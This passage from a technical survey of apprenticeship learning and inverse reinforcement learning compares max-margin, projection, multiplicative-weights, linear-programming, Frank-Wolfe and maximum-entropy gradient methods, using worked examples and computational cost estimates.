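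Geometrically, the margin t is the distance from μ(E) to the nearest point in the smallest convex region that contains the listed policies' feature expectations, and w points from there towards μ(E). An agent can mix the listed policies by drawing one at random at the start of an episode and following it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its components', so every point in the region belongs to some mixture. Once t is at most ε, some mixture's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, and the mixture and the expert perform almost equally well under any permitted reward.

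The loop returns a list of policies. For the true weights, at least one of them falls short of the expert by no more than ε, and Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer examine the policies and choose one. By a theorem about convex sets, the designer never needs to examine more than k + 1 of them. Alternatively, solving one more quadratic program gives the best mixture of the policies. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, shows how to turn a mixture into an ordinary policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, the new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the discounted number of times the mixture chooses it there.

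### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng give a second version whose reward step needs no quadratic program. Instead of comparing the expert with the whole list, it keeps a single running point m, the feature expectations of one mixture. Each round sets w = μ(E) − m and solves the forward problem. It then moves m to the point nearest the expert on the line from m to the new policy's feature expectations μ:

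m ← m + α(μ − m), where α = (μ − m)·(μ(E) − m) / ‖μ − m‖².

With 64 features, this takes a few hundred multiplications, compared with perhaps 10⁷ for the quadratic program. The original method still solves one quadratic program at the end to find the mixture it returns. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this last program by updating the mixture along with m. Each update gives the new policy probability α and multiplies the old probabilities by 1 − α.

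Syed simplifies the update further by setting m to the plain average of all the policies found so far. The final mixture gives each of these policies equal probability.

These savings are small, because on the grid one extra forward solution costs as much as 26 quadratic programs.

### Three policies and an expert

Suppose an environment has three deterministic policies, with feature expectations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expert's are (0.5, 0.4), and the list starts with (0, 0).

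The first two rounds are the same in both versions. The expert is 0.64 from the starting policy, and the weights w point along (0.5, 0.4). The policy (1, 0) scores best under these weights, so solving the forward problem returns it. In the second round, the mixture nearest to the expert is (0.5, 0), at a distance of 0.40. The weights now point along (0, 1), and solving the forward problem returns the policy (0, 1).

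The max-margin version now has all three policies on its list. Mixing them with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 reproduces the expert exactly, so the margin is zero and the loop ends after two forward solutions.

The projection version can only move along the line from (0.5, 0) to (0, 1), where the nearest point to the expert is (0.34, 0.32), at a distance of 0.18. Every point on that line contains (0, 0) and (1, 0) in equal proportions, but matching the expert takes five times as much of (1, 0) as of (0, 0). The method corrects the proportions slowly, and each correction requires another forward solution that returns a policy it already has.

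| Forward solutions | Max-margin | Projection | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 5 | | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 9 | | 0.07 | 0 |

As the distance gets small, each projection step removes only about 2% of it, so a tenfold reduction takes about 113 more forward solutions. The plain average reaches the expert after nine forward solutions only because the ten policies happen to divide in the ratio 1:5:4.

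If each forward solution takes as many multiplications as on the grid, the seven extra ones in the last row would take 1.8 × 10⁹ multiplications and save three small quadratic programs. The projection method has every policy it needs after two forward solutions, so it could avoid most of this work by solving the final quadratic program early. However, its stopping rule depends only on the running point, so it does not detect that the policies already found are sufficient.

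### How many rounds the proof allows

Abbeel and Ng's bound follows from the geometry of a single projection step. Let r be the distance from m to the expert. The new policy scores at least as well as the expert under w, so in the direction from m to the expert it lies at least r ahead of m. It can also lie off to the side, but by no more than D, the largest distance between any two feature expectations. Features between 0 and 1 give feature expectations between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so D is at most the diagonal of a cube with that side, √k/(1−γ). The distance r′ from the expert to the line through m and the new policy then satisfies

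r′ ≤ r · D/√(D² + r²).

The max-margin version does at least as well from the same starting point, because it searches a whole region that contains this line segment.

As long as r is above ε, each round multiplies the distance by at most D/√(D² + ε²). The distance starts no larger than D, so the loop must stop within

n = ln(√k/((1−γ)ε)) / [½ ln(1 + (1−γ)²ε²/k)]

rounds. For small ε this is close to 2k/((1−γ)²ε²) · ln(√k/((1−γ)ε)), which gives the published form, O(k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε))). (An intermediate inequality in the printed proof has k where the final one has √k. Taken literally, it would give a bound k times as large.)

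For k = 64 and (1−γ)ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 56,000 rounds. That accuracy is modest, since with γ = 0.99 it allows the learner to fall short by 10 when the best possible value is 100.

The logarithm comes from treating every round as though the distance had already fallen to ε. Squaring the inequality and taking reciprocals gives

1/r′² ≥ 1/r² + 1/D²,

so after n rounds r is at most D/√(n+1), and 6,400 rounds are enough. Syed proves essentially the same limit for the plain average. Zahavy and colleagues remove the logarithm from the projection method's bound by another route, described below.

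Abbeel and Ng's own experiment needed far fewer rounds. They divided the 128 × 128 grid into 64 square regions, each marked by one feature, and gave about a tenth of the regions a random positive reward. The expert followed an optimal policy, and the algorithms received its exact feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng plotted the distance to the expert over 30 rounds, averaged over 40 runs. The two versions converged at similar rates, and projection did slightly better, so the three-policy example does not show what usually happens. The plot's distance axis ends at 0.04, in units where each feature total runs from 0 to 1. Thirty rounds therefore brought the distance below 0.1, for which the formula allows 56,000 rounds.

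Part of the gap comes from the features. The agent is always in exactly one region, so its 64 rescaled feature totals sum to 1, and two such lists can differ by at most √2 instead of √64 = 8. With D = √2 in the same units, the bound without the logarithm drops to 200 rounds. The rest of the gap probably arises because the bound assumes the worst case, in which every new policy scores barely as well as the expert and lies as far to the side as possible.

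In the same paper, Abbeel and Ng drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. They ran 30 rounds on each recording and chose a policy by inspection. Each chosen policy reproduced the style of its recording. They do not report running times for either experiment.

### A game against the reward

The bound of 6,400 rounds grows in proportion to k because Euclidean distance adds up the gaps in all the features. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the learner loses at most the largest gap in any single feature. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) uses this to replace k with log k in the bound.

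They set up a game between an apprentice, who chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an adversary, who chooses the weights to make the apprentice look as bad as possible next to the expert:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ(E)].

The weights must sum to 1 and be non-negative, so the user must know for each feature whether more of it is good. The value v* is never negative, because for any fixed w some policy does at least as well as the expert, and the value of a game of this kind does not depend on who moves first.

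The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it solves the forward problem under the current weights and then multiplies the weight of feature i by β raised to the power gᵢ, where

gᵢ = ((1−γ)(μᵢ − μᵢ(E)) + 2)/4 and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

Here μ holds the new policy's feature expectations and T is the planned number of rounds. Because β is less than 1, features on which the apprentice is ahead lose weight relative to those on which it is behind, so the next forward solution makes up more of the shortfall. With 64 features and 100 rounds, β is 0.78, so one round changes the ratio of two weights by at most 22%. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of all T policies.

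With exact forward solutions and sufficiently long recordings, the theorem requires T of about 40.5 ln k/((1−γ)ε)². A user who doesn't know the sign of a feature includes both the feature and its negative, so matching Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards takes 2k + 1 features. The guaranteed numbers of rounds for (1−γ)ε = 0.1 are then:

| Method | 64 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, 2004 bound | 56,000 | 13.8 million |
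| Plain average | 6,400 | 1 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 19,700 | 40,100 |

The plain average has a smaller bound than multiplicative weights up to about 250 features, after which the order reverses. Each round still requires solving the full forward problem.

Knowing the signs also lets the apprentice outperform a poor expert. Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. The projection method copied this behavior. Multiplicative weights produced a policy that drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road, because that is better on every feature. For an expert who drove fast and ignored other cars, it produced an equally fast policy with 0.5 collisions per second instead of 1.1. If the user includes the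 negative of every feature, v* becomes zero and the method goes back to imitating the expert.

### One linear program instead of many rounds

Abbeel and Ng suggested in 2004 that a linear program might find the policy directly, although they expected exact solutions to be feasible only for small problems. Syed, Bowling and Schapire developed the idea in 2008, and Syed's thesis gives the details.

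The unknowns are visitation frequencies. For each state and action, x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s, a, s′) x(s, a), with x ≥ 0.

Every policy satisfies these equations, and every solution corresponds to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σₐ′ x(s, a′). The feature expectations are linear in x, since μᵢ = Σ φᵢ(s) x(s, a). The best reply to the adversary is therefore the solution of

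maximise y subject to y ≤ Σ φᵢ(s) x(s, a) − μᵢ(E) for every feature i,

together with the equations above. The program contains no reward, and nothing outside it has to solve a forward problem.

In the two-state example from the previous section, with γ = 0.9 and the agent starting in state 1, an expert who switches to state 2 and stays there makes 1 discounted visit to state 1 and 9 to state 2. If there is a feature for each state, no policy can exceed both counts, because the discounted visits always total 10. So y = 0 and the program returns the expert's policy. If instead the only feature marks state 2, and the expert hesitates and makes only 5 discounted visits to it, the program returns a policy that switches immediately. This policy makes 9 visits to state 2, so y = 4.

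The solver can also provide a reward, by returning a dual value for each feature constraint. These values are non-negative and sum to 1, and the computed policy is optimal when they are used as reward weights. However, they are the adversary's weights and need not resemble what the expert cared about.

On the 128 × 128 grid with four actions and 64 features, the program has 65,537 variables, 16,384 equations and 64 feature constraints. Syed quotes a worst-case estimate for linear programs that grows as the 3.5th power of the size, which here would be more than 10¹⁶ operations. In practice the solver was much faster. He measured how many seconds each method took on an ordinary desktop computer to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's value, averaging over ten trials:

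| Grid | Features | Multiplicative weights | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 114 | 31 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 406 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 589 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 11 |

The linear program was faster every time, but its speedup fell from a factor of 5 on the 128 × 128 grid to a factor of 3 on the 256 × 256 one. When Syed ran multiplicative weights with a linear program as the forward solver, the 128 × 128 grid took 4,953 seconds, so the speedup comes from solving one linear program instead of many.

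The last two rows also show that the number of rounds is an incomplete measure of running time. Increasing the number of features k from 64 to 2,304 less than doubles log k, but multiplicative weights took 38 times as long. Syed and Schapire describe computing a policy's feature expectations exactly by solving k systems of equations, one per feature, which would explain the increase if the code did this. Computing the policy's visitation frequencies once and summing them over each feature would avoid most of that work.

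The linear program did worse than multiplicative weights when the expert was poor. Syed built three simulated drivers, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the learned policies under randomly chosen weights. The driver who cared only about speed scored 8.25, the linear program's policy 8.84 and the multiplicative-weights policy 9.83. The order was the same for the other two drivers. The linear program maximizes only the smallest lead over the expert, not any improvement available elsewhere. Syed suspects that multiplicative weights tends to find those further improvements, and he proves that it has this property in certain games.

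The program also requires the full transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair, which would be 1.8 × 10¹³ variables for the robot arm from the opening section, with its 4.4 × 10¹² states. The round-based methods can instead use any forward solver, including one that learns from a simulator.

### Frank-Wolfe and the linear rate

Frank-Wolfe is a 1956 method for minimising a smooth convex function over a convex region. It suits regions where projecting a point is hard but minimising a linear function is easy. Zahavy and colleagues observe that the projection method is an instance of Frank-Wolfe. The region is K, which contains the feature expectations of all mixtures, and the function is ½‖x − μ(E)‖². The gradient at m is m − μ(E), the negative of w, so minimising the linear approximation over K means solving the forward problem under w. The standard Frank-Wolfe theorem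 then gives the bound without the logarithm.

The connection might also lead to a much faster method. In all the bounds so far, the number of rounds grows a hundredfold for ten times the accuracy. An algorithm with a linear rate shrinks the error by a fixed factor per round, so ten times the accuracy takes only a fixed number of extra rounds.

Plain Frank-Wolfe converges at a linear rate for this function if the target lies strictly inside K. The expert in the three-policy example lies strictly inside K, so the distance there eventually shrinks by a steady 2% per round. An expert who is optimal for some non-trivial reward lies on the boundary, and an estimate of μ(E) from a few recordings may lie outside K. Convergence would also be faster if K had curved sides, but its faces are flat. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that plain Frank-Wolfe cannot guarantee a linear rate here.

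They therefore add away steps, an older modification of Frank-Wolfe. In each round the algorithm compares moving towards the newly computed policy with moving directly away from the worst policy already in the mixture. In the three-policy example, the second forward solution left m at (0.34, 0.32), with a third of the mixture still on (0, 0). Moving towards (1, 0) would reduce the distance from 0.18 to 0.14, while moving away from (0, 0) reduces it to 0.05. The two directions are equally steep at that point, and the algorithm takes the away step in a tie. It still solves a forward problem every round, because the comparison requires the newly computed policy.

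With away steps, half the squared distance to the expert shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ρn), for an expert whose feature expectations lie in K, where

ρ = (1−γ)²C²/(8k).

C is the facial distance of K, the smallest distance between any face of K and the corners of K that are not on that face. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), C is 0.71, the distance from (0, 0) to the opposite side. For a real decision problem nobody knows C in advance, and Zahavy and colleagues leave bounding it as an open problem.

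The guarantee depends on the facial distance C, which becomes c = (1−γ)C in units where each feature total runs from 0 to 1. With 64 features and a target distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 4,500/c² rounds, which is fewer than 6,400 only if c exceeds 0.84. At a target of 0.01, c need only exceed about 0.1. If c were 0.01, reaching a distance of 0.1 could take 45 million rounds. Every deterministic policy is a potential corner, and the 128 × 128 grid has so many that the gaps may well be tiny.

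Zahavy and colleagues ran Frank-Wolfe with and without away steps, for 100 rounds on a 5 × 5 grid and 50 rounds in a driving simulator, and found a clear advantage for away steps. They solved the forward problems only roughly, by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and the advantage grew when they spent more computation on each one. They also analyse plain Frank-Wolfe for learners who have to estimate each policy's feature expectations from simulated trajectories. To keep the same bound on the number of rounds, these learners need a number of trajectories per round that grows with the square of the round number, so the thousandth round needs about a hundred times as many as the hundredth.

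### Small updates instead of forward solutions

In all these loops, the forward solver finds the best policy for the current weights, but game theory does not require a perfect reply. If both sides make small, stable improvements, their average play still approaches a solution. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) applies this with mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that includes multiplicative weights. Each round estimates the long-run cost Q(s, a) of every action under the current policy, multiplies the action's probability by exp(−Q(s, a)/τ) for some constant τ, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The cost function is then updated with one gradient step.

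With a known transition table, this saves little computation, because evaluating a randomised policy takes about as many multiplications per sweep as value iteration. It saves more when the learner has to gather its own transitions, because each round then needs one episode instead of a whole reinforcement learning run. Shani and colleagues prove that the total shortfall against the expert over K episodes is at most of order √K, plus an error that grows in proportion to K and depends on the number of recordings. Averaged over the episodes, the first part falls as 1/√K, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many episodes. The second part does not shrink with more episodes, and reducing it takes more recordings of the expert.

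Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use even smaller rounds and drop the features altogether. They work with costs, one for every state and action, and let the user supply a rough guess ĉ of what the costs are. Their problem is

min over c, u of max over x of α‖c − ĉ‖² + Σ (x_E(s, a) − x(s, a)) · d(s, a),

where d(s, a) = c(s, a) + (γE[u(s′)] − u(s))/(1−γ).

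Here x_E and x are the visitation frequencies of the expert and the apprentice, rescaled to sum to 1, and u is an estimate of the optimal value of each state. If u is correct, d(s, a) is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other, so the terms with x_E measure how far the expert falls short of optimal under c. The maximisation over x penalises any u that makes some d(s, a) negative. With α = 0, setting every cost to zero solves the problem, as in the opening section. A positive α makes the solution a compromise between the demonstrations and the guess.

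The algorithm updates c and u with ordinary gradient steps and x with multiplicative ones, estimating the gradients from samples. Each round uses three simulated transitions and one state-action pair drawn from the expert's behaviour. The algorithm doesn't need a transition table or a forward solver.

The number of rounds is correspondingly large. Junca and Leiva prove that the larger of these two quantities is sufficient, up to constants:

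α²S³A²/ε² and SA log(SA)/ε².

For the 128 × 128 grid with ε = 0.1 (on a scale where costs and values lie between −1 and 1), the second quantity is 7 × 10⁷. This omits a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which raises it to about 7 × 10¹¹ at γ = 0.99. In comparison, 6,400 rounds of Syed's plain average take at most 1.7 × 10¹² multiplications. The two accuracies measure different things and the constants are missing, but the totals suggest that removing the forward solver has replaced its computation with more rounds. The first quantity, which comes from the user's guess, is larger than the second once α exceeds about 0.0001. At α = 0.1 it reaches 7 × 10¹³, even without the omitted factors.

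In the main test, a shop with room for 15 items decides how many to order each day. The true ordering cost is 3 per item, the holding cost 0.5 and the selling price 15. The expert behaves as though the ordering cost were 5 and the holding cost 8, so it keeps too little stock. With α = 0.1 and a guess of 4 for the ordering cost, 2 for the holding cost and 14 for the selling price, the method recovered 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. Its ordering policy was optimal except at the five highest stock levels. The recovered values are close to the guess, so the result depends on having a reasonable one. In another test, the method received the true costs as its guess and outperformed the same expert at every α tried.

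The shop has only 136 combinations of stock level and order, and the first result averages 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, or ten million rounds. A linear program for 136 combinations is trivial to solve if the transition probabilities are known. In grid experiments, Junca and Leiva found that a larger α slowed convergence, as the theorem predicts. The theorem's guarantee does not cover those runs because they used larger steps than it prescribes, the prescribed ones being too small to be practical.

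## Gradient methods that still solve the forward problem

Abbeel and Ng's reward step solves a program with one constraint for each policy found so far. Instead of keeping these constraints, a gradient method defines a loss that measures how badly the current reward explains the expert's behavior, computes how the loss changes with each reward weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The subgradient method for Maximum Margin Planning already worked this way. A gradient method still has to solve the forward problem, because each step changes the reward and the loss depends on how an agent would behave under the new reward.

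Dropping the program saves little computation by itself, because the program was only a small part of each round. Larger savings have to come from taking fewer steps or doing less computation in each step.

### Fitting the expert's policy

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, a paper first presented in 2007, adjust the reward until the policy it produces resembles the expert's. Let ρ(s) be the share of recorded steps that the expert spends in state s, and π_E(a|s) the fraction of those steps on which the expert takes action a. The loss is

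J(w) = Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s) (π_w(a|s) − π_E(a|s))²,

where π_w is the learner's policy under the weights w. If π_w always took the best action, it would stay the same under small changes of the weights and then jump, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. Neu and Szepesvári therefore soften it:

π_w(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)).

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β controls how strongly the policy favours the best action. The derivative of this policy with respect to weight i is

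βπ_w(a|s) [∂Q*(s, a)/∂wᵢ − Σ_b π_w(b|s) ∂Q*(s, b)/∂wᵢ].

The only unknown here is the derivative of Q*. Changing a weight changes the reward, which can also change the optimal policy, and that seems to make the derivative hard to compute. But with a linear reward, Q*(s, a) is a maximum of linear functions of w, one for each policy. As in Maximum Margin Planning, its slope is that of whichever function attains the maximum. The derivative, written Φᵢ, therefore satisfies

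Φᵢ(s, a) = φᵢ(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Φᵢ(s′, π*(s′)),

where π* is the optimal policy under the current weights. This is an ordinary policy evaluation with feature i in place of the reward.

The slope jumps wherever two policies tie. In the two-state example, where the agent can stay or switch and γ = 0.9, the slope of Q*(1, switch) with respect to R₂ is 9 when R₂ is the larger reward and 0.9 when it is the smaller. Neu and Szepesvári prove that such points have measure zero, so randomly drawn weights almost never land on one.

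Each step requires one forward solution and one policy evaluation per feature. On the 128 × 128 grid, the evaluations for all 64 features take 16 times as many multiplications as the forward solution. Most of these multiplications are avoidable because the gradient of J depends only on a weighted sum of the derivatives over all states and actions. An algorithm can propagate the weights in that sum forward through the transitions once and multiply the result by each feature, which takes about as long as a single evaluation.

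### Why natural gradients help

Many different weights produce the same policy, and equal changes in the weights can have very unequal effects on behaviour. In the two-state example, the expert moves to state 2 and stays there. With β = 1, the softened policy chooses the expert's action in either state with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.9(R₂ − R₁))).

Raising both rewards together does not change the policy. Starting from zero rewards, where p = 0.5, a plain gradient step of size 1 closes 38% of the gap between p and 1. At p = 0.99, the same step size closes only 0.06% of the remaining gap, because changing the weights barely changes the policy.

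A natural gradient measures the length of a step by how far the policy moves. Let D be the table of derivatives of every action probability with respect to every weight. A small change Δ in the weights moves the policy by a squared distance of about ΔᵀDᵀDΔ, and the natural gradient is

(DᵀD)⁺ ∇J.

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which leaves out directions that do not affect the policy, such as raising both rewards together. In the two-state example, a small natural gradient step of size α closes about a fraction α of the gap for any value of p.

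Natural gradient updates also don't depend on the units of the features. Suppose a designer records a distance feature in centimetres instead of metres. Its values become 100 times larger, and so does the plain gradient for its weight. Each unit of that weight also has 100 times the effect on the reward, so a plain gradient step of the same size changes the reward 10,000 times as much. A natural gradient step changes the policy by the same amount in either unit.

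This takes more computation. The table D requires the separate derivatives for all 64 features, so the shortcut above no longer applies, and forming DᵀD takes another 2.7 × 10⁸ multiplications, as many as a forward solution requires.

### The 2007 experiments

Neu and Szepesvári tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, each of which succeeded 70% of the time. The reward combined five randomly constructed features. Each algorithm learned from ten 100-step trajectories of an optimal expert and ran for 100 iterations. The table gives the mean squared difference between the learned policy and the expert's.

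| Features | Natural gradient | Plain gradient | RPROP | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.0130 | 0.0473 |
| Linearly transformed | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0110 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed by noise | 0.0163 | 0.1377 | 0.0197 | 0.2473 |

RPROP is a gradient method that adapts the step size for each weight separately. The perturbation added random numbers of up to half a feature's maximum, so the true reward was no longer a combination of the learner's features.

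Plain gradients did best on the original features, and natural gradients did best on the other two sets. In theory, natural gradients should do equally well on the original and transformed features, so the difference between 0.0051 and 0 probably reflects variation between runs and the finite step size. The comparison with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method is not quite fair to either side. The gradient methods minimise the error measure used in the comparison, whereas max-margin has a different objective, but the paper scored max-margin on the best of its 100 policies. The paper gives no running times.

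Neu and Szepesvári also object that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (0, 1) and the learner's are (−0.1, 1), a distance of 0.1. If the true reward weights both features equally, the learner earns 10% less than the expert. If the first feature matters 100 times as much as the second, the weights are close to (1, 0.01), so the expert earns 0.01 and the learner −0.09. The difference is still 0.1, so the bound holds, but it is now ten times the expert's reward. A user who does not know the right scale cannot tell from the bound how well the learner performs relative to the expert.

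Fitting the policy avoids this problem, but the loss then penalizes every disagreement in a state equally, regardless of how much reward the agent loses as a result.

Neu and Szepesvári call the need to solve many decision problems a significant barrier. They suggest updating the reward and the solution to its decision problem incrementally and in parallel, since a small change in the reward should change the solution only slightly.

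### The maximum-entropy gradient

The softened policy randomises separately in each state, so it can favour one route over another that earns the same reward. Suppose three routes from A to B earn the same reward. One branches off immediately, and the other two share a road before they split. A policy that chooses uniformly among equally good actions takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The probabilities can be different on the way back from B to A.

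Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue for a distribution over whole paths. Many such distributions match the expert's feature totals, and they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random one. When moves always succeed, it has the form

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where f(ζ) holds the feature totals of path ζ, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all paths. The three routes now have equal probability.

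The log-likelihood of a demonstrated path is w·f(ζ) − ln Z(w). The derivative of ln Z(w) is Σ f(ζ)P(ζ), the average feature totals under the model, so the gradient over all demonstrations is

expert's average feature totals − model's average feature totals.

The maximum entropy update resembles the Maximum Margin Planning update, but it uses an average over all paths instead of the single best path. This average changes smoothly with the weights, so the likelihood is differentiable. When transitions are deterministic, any local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum.

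On the earlier map, the expert's route crosses six road cells and the alternative crosses four grass cells. With a cost of 1 per cell, the model gives the road a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. A gradient step of size 0.05 lowers the cost of road to 0.74 and raises the cost of grass to 1.18, which increases the probability to 57%. Two more steps bring it to 80% and then 87%. If the expert took the grass on one trip in five, the updates would stop at 80%, where the model's feature totals match the expert's. The method can therefore fit behaviour that no single best route explains.

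### The backward and forward passes

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all. Ziebart and colleagues compute the average with two passes over the states. The backward pass starts with Z(s) = 1 in every state and repeats

Z(s, a) = exp(R(s)) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Z(s′), Z(s) = Σₐ Z(s, a)

for a fixed number of steps. The probability of action a in state s is then Z(s, a)/Z(s). The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses these probabilities to compute how likely the agent is to be in each state at each step:

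Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ,ₐ Dₜ(s) P(a|s) T(s, a, s′).

Summing Dₜ over time gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's features by its expected visits and summing over states gives the model's feature totals.

The backward pass is a forward problem in the sense used here. With deterministic moves, ln Z(s) follows undiscounted soft value iteration. On the 128 × 128 grid, 990 steps in each direction take 5.2 × 10⁸ multiplications, about twice as many as one forward solution. The 64 features add only a million more, because the method does not evaluate a policy for each feature.

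In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible transitions. After they discarded unusable trips, about 1,850 remained for training and 7,403 for testing. Each destination defines its own decision problem, so with 500 steps in each direction, one gradient over all the training trips would take about 1.7 × 10¹² multiplications if each trip had a different destination. They reduced the computation by considering only a fixed set of reasonably good paths for each trip, which assumes that drivers take no other paths. They also used an online version of gradient descent.

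The most likely path under the fitted model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3% for Maximum Margin Planning and 77.3% for a model that randomises at each state. These differences are statistically significant but small.

The two passes are only approximate when moves can fail. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) shows this with examples and reports that Ziebart confirmed it. The paper's exact model multiplies the probability of a path under the environment's dynamics by the exponential of its reward. If a single action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, this model gives the better state a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%, although the agent cannot influence the outcome. The 2008 forward pass uses the environment's 50%, so it does not compute the averages that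 the exact model's gradient requires.

Snoswell and colleagues compute them exactly by combining the total weights of all paths leading into and out of each transition. Demonstrations of different lengths need separate sums, so a basic version takes time quadratic in the length of the longest demonstration. Padding reduces this to linear time, which is up to about 1,000 times faster if the longest demonstration has 1,000 steps. They report that exact gradients also recover better rewards. The exact method still fits a model that treats luck partly as choice, as the 73% in the example shows. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by randomising only the agent's actions.

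### Measured costs of the derivative

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the policy that randomises at each state but replaced the squared loss with the likelihood of the expert's recorded actions. For each recorded action, the gradient is

β [Φᵢ(s, a) − Σ_b π_w(b|s) Φᵢ(s, b)],

the feature expectations after the expert's action minus the average over the actions that the model might take.

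The likelihood has an advantage over the squared loss when the current reward is badly wrong. If the model in the two-state example gives the expert's action a probability of 1%, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is 25 times as large as that of the squared loss. The squared loss is almost flat there, so a learner that starts there can get stuck.

Ratia and colleagues computed the derivatives Φᵢ in three ways: by iterating the equation for Φᵢ until it converged, by inverting a matrix, and by stopping after a single step. They tested all three on a sailing problem in which a boat has to reach a goal quickly in changing wind. The table gives the time for 100 iterations and the total reward of the learned policy, averaged over ten runs. The expert's total reward was −11.76.

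| Derivative | Likelihood | Squared policy loss | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated to convergence | 332 s, −11.76 | 376 s, −1,630 | 523 s, −15,440 |
| Matrix inverse | 53 s, −11.76 | 48 s, −2,035 | 48 s, −395 |
| One step | 35 s, −11.76 | 37 s, −416 | 35 s, −16,814 |

Running time depended far more on how the derivative was computed than on the choice of method. An iteration of the likelihood method, including its forward solution, took 0.35 seconds with the one-step derivative and 3.3 seconds with the fully iterated derivative, which accounted for about 90% of the longer time. With the one-step derivative, most of the time went to solving the forward problem.

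The likelihood method did equally well with all three derivatives, probably because it needs only a rough uphill direction. Multiplicative weights uses the same quantities to compare the learner with the expert, so errors in them can make its updates wrong, although it also did badly with the converged values. The squared loss shows the weakness mentioned earlier. Its policies agreed with the expert's in at least about 91% of states, but a few wrong moves ruined the total because sailing straight into the wind has a weight of −100,000.

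The paper describes the matrix inverse as an approximation that takes polynomial time and the iteration as taking exponential time. That seems mistaken, since both solve the same linear equations for a fixed greedy policy, and the number of sweeps the iteration needs grows only with the horizon and the logarithm of the accuracy. The inverse was faster on these small problems, but on the 128 × 128 grid the iteration would take about a thousandth as many multiplications as the inverse, as it did for Ng and Russell's program.

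Another approach removes the kinks in Q* instead of relying on their rarity. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Burdick, 2017) replaces the maximum in the value update with a smooth function. One such function is

(1/κ) ln Σₐ exp(κQ(s, a)),

whose derivative is an average of the actions' derivatives, with most of the weight on the best action. An algorithm can then update the values and their derivatives in the same sweeps. The smooth function overestimates the maximum by at most (ln A)/κ, and over many steps this can add up to (ln A)/(κ(1−γ)). With four actions and γ = 0.99, keeping the values within 1 of the truth requires κ of about 140. The derivative is now defined everywhere, but a step still needs a full set of sweeps.

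### One policy update per reward step

If the expert is entropy-regularised, the smooth update with κ = 1 is exact. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, the journal version of a 2022 paper, start from this model. The expert's policy is then

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

When the discounted log-probabilities are summed along the expert's path, the value terms cancel in pairs, as in potential shaping. The expected log-likelihood is then the expert's expected total reward minus the expected value of the starting state. For a linear reward, the gradient of this log-likelihood is the expert's feature expectations minus those of the optimal policy under the current weights. Zeng and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, maximising this likelihood is the dual of a maximum-entropy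 problem, so both approaches give the same policy.

Computing this gradient exactly requires the optimal policy for the current reward. Economists have used such nested loops for decades, and some avoid them with two-step estimators that first estimate the policy from data. Zeng and colleagues keep the forward problem but solve it only partially. Each round of their algorithm does the following:

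1. Estimate the soft action values Q of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Set the new policy proportional to exp(Q).
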